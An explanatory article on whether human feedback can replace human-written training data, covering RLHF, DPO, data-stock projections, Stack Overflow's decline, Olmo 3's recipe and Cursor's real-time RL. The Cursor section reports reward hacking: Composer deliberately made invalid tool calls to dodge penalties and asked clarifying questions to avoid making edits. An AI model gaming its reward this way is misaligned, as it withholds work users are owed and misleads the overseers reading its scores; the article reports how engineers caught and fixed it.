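# Can human feedback on AI output replace human-written training data, and what does it do to the variety of what models write?

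## What is human feedback, and why might it have to stand in for human writing?

Human feedback is any response a person gives to a language model's output that a developer then uses to train the model. It may be a click on the better of two answers, a rating, a correction typed over a draft or a complaint in the next message. Human-written data is text, code and other work that people produced without starting from a model's draft. The first language models learned only from human-written data, and developers later added feedback to refine models already trained on text. This arrangement is becoming harder to sustain because developers' demand for text is catching up with everything people have ever published, and many people who used to write things now ask a model to write them and spend their effort judging and fixing the result.

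### From web text to a helpful answer

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. To train one, developers split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a token averages about 0.8 of an English word). The model is given a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the human author used slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a base model, which has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and many styles only by predicting what people wrote.

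A base model continues documents, which is different from helping people. Suppose a customer emails an online shop to say that her lamp arrived broken, she is leaving on Friday, and she wants her money back. Given that email, a base model may continue with another customer's complaint, because web pages often list complaints one after another. It will also copy the nastier habits of its sources. Further training has to correct this, as Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

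Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect many requests, each paired with a good reply called a demonstration, and train the model to predict the next token in this text, as they did for the base model. The model then imitates good replies instead of web pages in general. At first, only people could write replies good enough for this, but models now write most of them, according to Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

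In preference training, which comes next, people judge answers instead of writing them. Coyne describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, workers called annotators rank several answers to the same request. If more than one annotator judged the same answers, the designers combine their judgements, for instance by majority vote. They use the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

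### One email, four kinds of data

An employee of the shop can help train a model on the case of the customer with the broken lamp in several ways.

She can write the reply herself from scratch. That takes perhaps ten minutes and produces a demonstration of about a hundred words, all of which are training material. The reply can also contain things no model would have come up with, such as that this shop never wants broken lamps back.

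Or she can make a preference comparison, which means clicking on the better of two drafts from a model. This takes seconds. The record holds the two drafts and her choice, but not her reasons. If both drafts tell the customer to post the lamp back, choosing between them can't add the shop's real policy to the data.

If she edits a draft, she deletes the sentence about posting the lamp back, types a new one and sends the email. Developers can use the corrected email, most of which is still the model's wording, as an example for a model to imitate. They can also pair it with the original draft as a comparison in which the better version is known.

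She can also reply to the model: "Too stiff, and we don't ask for broken goods back." This records her reason, which a click would not. But a person or program has to turn the remark into a better draft or a score before it can be used for SFT or to train a reward model.

Even if she does none of this deliberately, she gives implicit feedback when she sends a draft without changes. An annoyed second email from the customer is implicit feedback too. Such signals take almost no effort to collect, but they are hard to interpret, since an unchanged draft may mean that the draft was good or that the employee was busy. Of all these, only the demonstration is human-written data, because in every other case a person is responding to something a model wrote.

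What a judgement means also depends on the question the annotator was asked. Coyne separates three roles that annotators can play. An annotator who decides which draft best fits company policy is extending the designers' judgement to a new case, and the designers may overrule her. An annotator who judges whether a statement in the draft is true provides evidence, which the designers have reason to consider even where they disagree. A representative group that decides what the system should be allowed to produce exercises a kind of authority, like a small legislature. The distinction affects how designers should treat disagreement. A majority vote turns a 60 to 40 split into a win for one side, which does little harm if the minority made mistakes but loses information if the minority likes a different sort of email.

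### From clicks to a score

To turn choices into numbers, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each draft has a hidden score, r, and that only the gap between two scores affects which draft people pick:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here P is the probability that a person prefers draft A to draft B, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two drafts as answers to the same request, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point higher, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is only meaningful in comparison with another.

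Developers never observe r directly, so they collect many choices and adjust the reward model until the formula gives those choices the highest probability it can. The reward model can then score emails that no annotator has seen. This makes the method practical, because thousands of human choices can steer training on millions of new answers. The formula also puts all annotators on one scale. If 60% of them like brisk emails and 40% like warm ones, brisk emails get a score about 0.4 points higher, and the scores don't show that annotators were split into two groups.

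The reinforcement learning step then looks for the model that does best on this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression x is a request, such as the customer's email, and y is an answer that the model produces. The symbol π stands for the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability with which it gives answer y to request x. The starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT, is π_ref. E means the average over requests and over the answers that π gives to them, so the first term is the average reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

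KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

This second term is the KL penalty, and developers choose the number β to set how much reward the model loses for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model produced one particular apology once in a thousand tries and the trained model produces it once in ten. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1, each appearance of that apology loses 0.46 points of reward. Training should make the apology that likely only if its score makes up for the loss.

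Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward model had overrated it. The objective that includes the penalty has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model's probabilities according to reward.

Stanford researchers introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It builds on that solution but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's.

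### The stock of old text

AI "running out of data" can mean either of two shortages. Developers may use up the text that people have already written, or people may write less new text because models do the work for them. The two shortages have different possible remedies.

The standard projection for the usable stock of public human text comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gives an 80% chance that developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

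Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain the new estimate in the full paper, which they first posted under the same title and later rewrote to include it. They start from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages, and assume about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. A simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion raw tokens. They judge that only 10% to 40% of this text is worth training on after duplicates are removed. But they also estimate that training on the same text several times is equivalent to multiplying the stock by three to five.

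The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that pace would bring them to about 330 trillion, in line with the projection's median date of 2028 for full use of the stock. Developers could reach that point sooner, because many "overtrain", meaning that they train a small model on far more text than its size calls for, since a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues project that the stock will be fully used by 2027 with fivefold overtraining, and by 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

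These dates are uncertain, since they have moved before. In 2022 the same group forecast that developers would be using all high-quality text by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could beat books and papers as training text, which multiplied the estimated stock of good text by five. The finding that repeating text does little harm multiplied it by another two to five. A better filter could shift the date again. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts the stock between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens and still concludes that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. Outsiders can hardly check whether any developer has reached that point, since the leading companies no longer disclose what they train on.

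Training would not stop once developers had used all the available human-written text. They could keep using it, but they could no longer improve a model by adding more. Web text grows roughly linearly while computing power for training grows exponentially, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Epoch AI expects images, audio and video to fill part of the gap, perhaps enlarging the stock tenfold, and model-written text to fill more of it. It gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. By its account, tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers were enough to start training on trillions of tokens that the model generated. This works when a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether an email to a disappointed customer is any good. Work like that needs a judge, usually a person or a model that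 stands in for one.

### The flow of new text

The other shortage is of writing about new things, which even an endless archive of past writing would lack. When a software library comes out, somebody has to run into its bugs and write about them. For some fifteen years, programmers did this on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site whose pages became standard training material for language models.

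Stack Overflow users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports these counts from the site's public database. The yearly total fell from 1.34 million in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025, about a twelfth as many.

AI does not explain all of the decline. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points out that it began long before generative AI, and that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes in the site's rules make the later numbers harder to interpret. The cleanest test covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less: its Russian-language version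 and a Chinese counterpart, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT, and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was still weak. By the end of the six months, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the other sites. They treat 25% as a minimum, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites as well. The votes that posts received hardly changed, and experts cut back about as much as beginners, so the decline was not limited to low-quality posts.

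Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that, three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend. That trend was already downward, so the earlier decline does not explain the gap, though the strike and the rule changes may account for some of it. They also used a language model, checked against human labels, to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

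Those are shares of a much smaller total, so by a rough estimate hard questions have become rarer too, not just the ones a manual could answer. If Python questions fell by the same four fifths, then out of every 100 questions that the old trend implied, 15 would have been advanced, and about 11 advanced ones remain. Another of their results is more reassuring. The losses are largest in the popular languages, where models already have the most to learn from, and smallest in the obscure ones.

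Programmers adopted AI early, and one website doesn't represent all human writing. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people go more for company than for answers, has seen no comparable drop. Still, people inside the industry have worried about the general pattern. In *AI Is Creating "Doom Loops" All Over the Economy*, Tangermann (2026) reports that an internal Microsoft document described a "doom loop" in which AI products undercut the publishers whose text the models need. The document surfaced in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

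The web keeps growing, and a rising share of the growth comes from models. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran almost half a million English-language web pages through an AI-writing detector. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the figure was over one third. In samples from 2026, the rate was about 9% on .com sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

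Detectors make mistakes, but probably too few to change the overall finding. In samples from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the program flagged about 1% of .com pages, which suggests its false-alarm rate. A second detector gave the same result on 96% of pages, though Pew Research Center warns against treating the result for any single page as final. More importantly, "signs of AI authorship" covers text that a model edited heavily as well as text that it wrote outright, so some of these pages began as a person's own draft. Developers who collect web text have trouble telling human writing from model output, which matters because models get worse when they are trained repeatedly on unselected model output (model collapse).

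### Where the questions went

A programmer with a puzzling error now asks a chatbot, tries the answer, and writes back that the error is still there. On Stack Overflow, this exchange would have become a public page that any developer could use to train a model. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that in a chat it becomes feedback belonging to the company that runs the model.

There is a great deal of AI output for people to give feedback on. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. So one company's models were producing roughly 7% to 20% as much text as everyone online, and much of it went to a person who could accept it, fix it or object. About half of American adults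 now use chatbots, and 24% use them every day, according to Pew.

A person who picks, rates, corrects and answers gives the developer information, but she is responding to what a model has already written. The broken-lamp case suggests that some of what she knows may never come up, so it is unclear whether such responses can substitute for original writing as training data.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt many times, or different prompts. If a base model writes a hundred replies to the customer, they will vary widely and several will be useless. After training on people's preferences, a model tends to write a hundred competent replies that sound much alike. This loss of diversity through training is called narrowing here, and "mode collapse" in much of the literature. It matters little to one shop, but when thousands of shops send and publish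 nearly the same email, those emails become part of the next model's training data.

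## Where has feedback already replaced human-written examples?

Feedback has replaced human-written examples in post-training but hardly at all in pretraining, where models still learn from trillions of tokens of human-written text. Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI and Meta moved much of their annotators' effort from writing example answers to comparing a model's answers. Since then, models have done most of the writing and much of the comparing.

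Human feedback replaces human writing when annotators choose between drafts instead of writing answers. This is different from having one model write the drafts and another pick the best, which replaces both human writing and human feedback with model output.

### From writing answers to choosing them

Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary headed TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI gathered 123,169 posts with such summaries to test whether human judgements could improve a model beyond what imitation could achieve. They first trained models to imitate the posters' own summaries. Then they hired labellers to read posts and pick the better of two summaries. They trained a reward model on 64,832 of these choices and used it to train the summarisers further by reinforcement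 learning.

Labellers preferred a feedback-trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Labellers preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

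This may be because training a model to predict human text does not penalise invented facts more heavily than wrong synonyms, and it teaches the model to copy bad summaries along with good ones. A reward model can penalise invented facts and bad summaries.

However, this result shows only that careful judging beat casual writing. The posters wrote their summaries quickly for Reddit, while the labellers had detailed instructions, a chat room for questions and regular reviews of their work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison, so nobody had tested careful judging against careful writing. The winning models had also been trained to imitate human-written summaries before they learned from feedback.

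OpenAI then tried the method on instructions of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to do what people ask. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. These margins measure the combined effect of demonstrations and comparisons, because InstructGPT had learned from both and the original GPT-3 had no post-training.

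Meta stopped buying human-written answers while developing Llama 2, a chat model released in 2023. Its team had set aside millions of examples from outside collections because a few thousand carefully written ones gave better results. Meta paid annotators to write more of these, but stopped at 27,540 after the team compared the annotators' answers with the model's own on 180 examples and was surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. Meta then put its annotation budget into comparisons, in which annotators chose the better of two model answers, and collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for every written example.

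Llama 2's annotators still wrote the request for each comparison, then chose between answers from two versions of the model and marked how much better their choice was. As the model improved, a reward model trained on its older answers became less reliable, so Meta gathered new comparisons in weekly batches. Developers who rely on feedback therefore have to keep collecting it, whereas a good demonstration stays usable for longer.

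### Is judging really easier than writing?

Many on the Llama 2 team initially favoured human-written examples, since a written answer carries far more information than a click recording a preference. They changed their minds because even good annotators write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates them all also learns from their worst answers. Imitation also limits the model to what the best annotators can write. But people can judge work they couldn't produce themselves, and the team compared this to how most of us can't paint but can still appreciate and criticise a painting.

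The point about uneven writing is the most convincing, because Meta saw the worst answers disappear from the model's output during training. The claim that people agree more when they compare answers than when they write them holds mainly for answers that differ a lot. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when they had called the difference negligible. As models improve and their drafts become more similar, annotators will face more of these near-ties.

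The painting argument is true but limited, because a person who picks the better of two model outputs does not add a new one.

### When models write the answers and judge them

Lambert says the next change came with models as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Within a year or two, such models were writing better answers than most people could supply in bulk, and they had become far more consistent at grading answers.

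Models could also supply far more examples than people could. Alpaca, a well-known set of model-written examples from 2023, has 52,000 examples totaling about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked reasoning from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens. The shop employee in the earlier example needed ten minutes to write a hundred-word reply. At her pace, people would need about 13 million hours to write as much as OpenThoughts 3 contains.

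Judging also became cheap. A human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes over ten dollars, by Lambert's estimate, while a judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, describes one widely copied method. Developers collect answers to each request from 20 outside models and from the model in training. GPT-4o scores each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it follows the instructions. The answer with the highest average score becomes the preferred one, and a random pick from the rest becomes the rejected one. The resulting pair, made without a human annotator, has the same form as an annotator's comparison and works with DPO in the same way.

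People can still steer such a judge by giving it criteria. According to Lambert, Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of this idea. It begins with a list of written principles. The model answers a request, checks its answer against a principle such as "Is the answer truthful?", and revises it. After several rounds, developers train the model to imitate the final revision. In a further step, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices replace those of annotators.

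Since late 2024, developers have also used rubrics, which are marking schemes for individual requests. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's ten items are firm rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are softer, such as that the language should stimulate curiosity. A judge model marks an answer against the items, and the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. This lets developers use reinforcement learning on work that no program can check.

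In most pipelines a model also writes the rubric, sometimes working from a reference answer. A model could write most of the rubric for the broken-lamp email, but someone at the shop would have to add that the reply must not ask for the lamp back.

Academic studies find that preference labels from models and from humans give comparable results, but the leading companies still pay for human labels and regard them as a competitive advantage. They may be wasting money, or the studies may be missing something. Lambert points out that early studies tested little besides chat. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but unbiased, while model labels are consistent but biased. Human annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many labels. A model judge that gives higher scores to long answers, or to its own style, makes the same error every time.

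### One complete recipe

Commercial developers publish little about their data, so the best-documented case comes from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of models along with the data and code for every stage of development. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely web pages, code and scientific papers. The post-training data is very different, as the table shows for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons step by step before it answers.

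| Stage | Amount of data | Who wrote the answers | How the good ones were identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.3 million examples | other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | test programs, checks on stated constraints, filters for incomplete or repetitive text |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | the larger model's answer counts as the better one |
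| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 requests | Olmo 3 itself | answer keys, test programs, constraint checks, and Qwen3 32B as judge for chat |

The DPO stage uses no human or AI judge. Ettinger and colleagues gave each request to a model with 32 billion parameters and to one about fifty times smaller, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. At Lambert's prices, human labels for the 200,000 pairs of answers would have cost at least $200,000 and perhaps more than $2 million. The computing to train the 32-billion-parameter model from start to finish cost about $2.75 million.

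One of their experiments compared demonstrations with choices. They further trained a development version of the model to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, and its average score on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because it had already learned from better material. When they instead paired each of the same answers with a much worse one from the small model and trained on the comparisons, the score rose to 72.9. Comparisons could therefore still improve the model when imitating the same answers made it worse. Stiennon and colleagues had found an advantage for comparisons in 2020 with human labellers. That advantage seems to come at least partly from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, whether a person or a machine chooses between them.

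For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, the team added pairs of answers picked by GPT-4.1. At first this didn't work, because all the candidate answers came from strong models and were too similar in quality for the new model to learn much from the comparisons. Meta's reward model had similar trouble with near-ties. The method began to work once the team added answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. GPT-4.1 also favoured long answers, so to keep Olmo 3 from becoming long-winded, the team discarded chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

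People did give feedback on Olmo 3, but on whole models. Staff tried out candidate versions by hand in what they called "vibe tests". Nearly all the testers preferred a version trained to be brief over one with higher benchmark scores, and the team followed their preference. A few such opinions can shape every answer the model gives.

Olmo 3's recipe also relies heavily on other models. The models that wrote and judged its training data had learned from human text, and Olmo 3 learns indirectly from any human feedback used to train them. The Allen Institute could leave annotators out of most steps because other organisations had already built models good enough to copy, but a company training the world's strongest model has no better one to copy.

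### What people still write and grade

People still write many of the requests. About 300,000 of the requests used to train Olmo 3 Instruct came from WildChat, a public archive of more than a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. These requests are human-written data, even though a model wrote all the replies. But models wrote many of the mathematics and coding requests in the Olmo 3 mix, and some of the follow-up questions in its practice conversations.

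Experts write answer keys. Part of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used college-level questions with answers that specialists had written for exams, and a judge model compared Olmo's answers with theirs. An answer key may be only a line long, but it lets developers score any number of attempts. Lambert adds that people still have to create the benchmarks for comparing models, including the correct answers, and that models now write better demonstrations than people do, except on the hardest reasoning problems.

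Preference labels come from both people and models. NVIDIA, for example, trains its models on human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI and on judgements by models. Some research suggests sending the difficult comparisons to people and the routine ones to a model. This division fits the rest of Lambert's account, in which people still do the work that models do least reliably. It also means that the comparisons left to people get harder with each new model.

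### Five hours from user to update

The annotators described so far all knew they were producing training data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gets feedback from programmers doing their jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses these programmers' behaviour to retrain its coding model, Composer.

Each round takes about five hours and begins when Cursor deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of its Composer model. Composer suggests changes to users' code, and the editor records how they respond, for instance whether they keep an edit or write back to complain. Cursor's systems calculate rewards from billions of tokens of these interactions, and training then makes well-received behaviour more likely. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that nothing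 important has got worse. If it passes, it replaces the old version and the next round starts.

Cursor's speed matters, as did Meta's weekly collection of new comparisons, because feedback is most useful for training the version of the model that produced the output. If Cursor were slower, it would be training its current model on feedback about an earlier version's output. Even when the feedback is fresh, it is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of interactions.

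Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the retrained model and others the old one. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but the old model had already been trained extensively in simulated coding environments. The first two measures are close to those used to calculate the rewards. They show that the method improves what it rewards, but they are weaker evidence that the code is better in ways users don't notice within the hour.

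Training against live behaviour also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In one case, the problem involved the tools Composer often calls, for instance to open a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call. Discarded examples could not receive a bad reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when a task was likely to go wrong. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

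The other hack was harder to spot because it looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. Engineers saw the drop on their charts and changed the reward.

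Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done object to bad output that might pass a benchmark. They reason that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Both hacks arose because the reward didn't capture this. Engineers watching a chart noticed the second one, so live feedback still needed people who knew what to look for.

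Cursor has not relied on its users alone. Lambert recounts that, to train the later Composer 2.5, Cursor had a model read the coding model's attempts, look for common bugs and insert a hint where it found one. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often as coding models take on longer tasks, but they expect that feedback to be clearer because users will be judging finished work.

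### Turning complaints into training data

Unlike Cursor, most developers can't see what happens to their model's output after the user copies it, so they have only the conversation. Meta used none of its own users' data for Llama 2's demonstrations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers of how to learn from chats, also used a public source, WildChat, for its conversations.

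GPT-4o sorted the users' messages. In 26.5% of them, the user repeated a request and added feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Among messages after the fifth in a conversation, the share of repeated requests with feedback was 83%. People who are happy with an answer mostly leave or move on to something else, so the feedback a developer gets from conversations is mainly complaints. These are also short, averaging 272 characters, compared with 725 for an opening request.

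Jin and colleagues tried two ways of using this material. In the first, the model reads the complaint and rewrites its answer, and the rewrite is paired with the original for DPO as the preferred version. The second works for requests where the user didn't reply to the model's answer. A model summarises each user's past conversations in a short profile, noting, for example, that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. The model in training then writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the profile, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair.

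The researchers applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 model judge, from each user's point of view, whether Llama's answer was better than ChatGPT's original one. The original Llama's answers won 32.5% of these comparisons, compared with 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training on profile-based rewards. Ten people, who judged 50 answers each, preferred the trained models to the original Llama 73% to 74% of the time.

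Only about 6 of the 19.5 points gained came from the users' complaints. Jin and colleagues also ran a version of the rewriting method in which the model answered again from scratch without seeing the complaint. That version won 46.3%, so about 14 points of the gain needed no feedback from the user. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well a model follows instructions, the complaints made almost no difference, with scores of 35.2% with them and 34.7% without. Profiles did little there either, raising the score from 77.0% to 77.9%.

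Users' comments mattered more for personalising answers. When the models also had access to a profile when answering, those trained on complaints won 62.5% of comparisons on personalisation, against 54.6% for those trained on fresh answers. This makes sense, since a complaint mostly reflects the person who made it. Training on conversations from 1,268 users also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten.

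Without a filter to remove poor requests and rewrites that made things worse, the gain from complaints on the user test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filter was a reward model, so the method needs a reward model before it can learn from real users. The experiment may still understate how much complaints can help, because the users were complaining about ChatGPT's replies. Jin and colleagues replaced those replies with new ones written by Llama, to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, so the complaints no longer referred to the replies in the data.

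### Simulated users

WildChat had too few examples of people working through difficult problems, so Jin and colleagues used a simulated user to test reasoning. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the wrong steps, and had the simulated user point out where the mistake was without correcting it. Llama's average score on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, with gains in both science and mathematics. Although the user was simulated, the feedback depended on human annotators having found the errors.

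Models can also simulate the user's judgement. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models on about 130,000 WildChat conversations to write what the user would say next. Before each message, the simulator privately writes what the user is thinking, whether the assistant followed the instructions, and a rating from 1 to 5. A developer can train an assistant on conversations with the simulator and use the ratings as rewards, without a separate judge. Assistants trained this way matched those trained with an outside judge model, using less than half the computation.

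Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the private reactions after reading what each user said next; the users themselves recorded none. It labelled 85% of the reactions neutral, so most of the ratings are one model's guess about someone who revealed little. On conversations it had not seen, the largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size, told only to act like a user, reached 0.42. Training made the smallest simulator much better at predicting when a real user would complain, but the largest did slightly worse than its untrained counterpart.

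Jackson and colleagues prefer real users for this reason. They argue that a simulated computer behaves almost exactly like a real one, while a simulated person introduces errors that training then builds on. Simulated users are cheap, can run without breaks and can give negative feedback on an assistant before anyone has to use it. But Naous and colleagues trained theirs on people's conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. Only real conversations will show a developer that users have started to want something new from a model, or to object to something new in it.

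## What can feedback teach a model, and what can it not?

Feedback can teach a model which of its possible answers people want, and this takes surprisingly little data. Feedback is a slow way to teach new facts or methods, because each choice between drafts conveys very little information. People who only choose between drafts also can't pass on anything that none of the drafts contains.

### How much information is in a click?

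A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two drafts therefore carries at most 1 bit. A choice of the best among K drafts carries at most log2 K bits, which is 2 bits for four drafts and 4 bits for sixteen. Mistakes lower the figure. If a judge picks the better of two drafts with probability p, each choice carries at most

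1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain a two-way outcome is. A judge who is right 84% of the time supplies about 0.37 bits per choice, and this falls fast as the drafts get closer in quality. On pairs that annotators called nearly equal, Meta's reward model for Llama 2 agreed with them 55% of the time. A judge that accurate would supply about 0.007 bits per choice, so about 140 of her choices would provide as much information as one that was certain to be right.

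Llama 2's 27,540 written answers may have held more information than its 1,418,091 comparisons. The comparisons hold at most one bit each, or 1.42 million bits in total. Assuming that each written answer was 200 tokens long and that each token carried 2 bits the model could not have predicted, each answer would hold 400 bits and the whole set about 11 million, almost eight times as much as the comparisons. If the annotators were right 84% of the time, the comparisons would hold only about half a million bits. Meta's annotators also marked how much better their choice was, on four levels. That makes eight possible responses and raises the maximum to 3 bits a comparison, or 4.3 million in total, which is still less than half of the estimate for the written answers.

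The number of bits doesn't measure how useful the data is, though. Many of those 11 million bits record word choices, such as whether an annotator wrote "sorry" or "apologies", and a model that imitates the answers picks up these habits too. A comparison contains far fewer bits, but nearly all of them concern which answer is better. This helps explain how Meta could move its budget to comparisons and still improve the model.

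### The same count for reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord extends this kind of counting to reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative (AIGI). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that uses word frequencies and context can predict the next token much better than chance, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. He checks this against rough figures for GPT-4, whose trillion or so parameters and ten trillion training tokens leave room to store about 3 bits per token.

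In reinforcement learning on tasks with a pass-or-fail check, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and only after finishing it. The first version of DeepSeek R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each competition mathematics problem. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or more needs around a million tokens. He concludes that for the same amount of computing, reinforcement learning offers a model between a thousandth and a millionth of the information that pretraining does.

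If the model succeeds with probability p, an attempt gives it at most H(p) bits of information. That is 1 bit, the maximum, when it succeeds half the time, 0.08 when it succeeds once in a hundred tries, and 0.0015 when it succeeds once in ten thousand. With imitation, the model learns more from a token the less it expected it, so a token in human text to which it gave one chance in ten thousand provides 13 bits. Reinforcement learning is therefore weakest where the model has the most to learn. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of hitting the right one at least once, while a human-written sentence shows it the token directly.

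These numbers are upper limits, and Ord gives reasons to treat them with caution. A model may not absorb everything in its training text, and graded rewards for partial success can carry more than 1 bit. Some bits also matter more than others, since it is always important whether an attempt worked but rarely important exactly how a hasty forum comment was worded.

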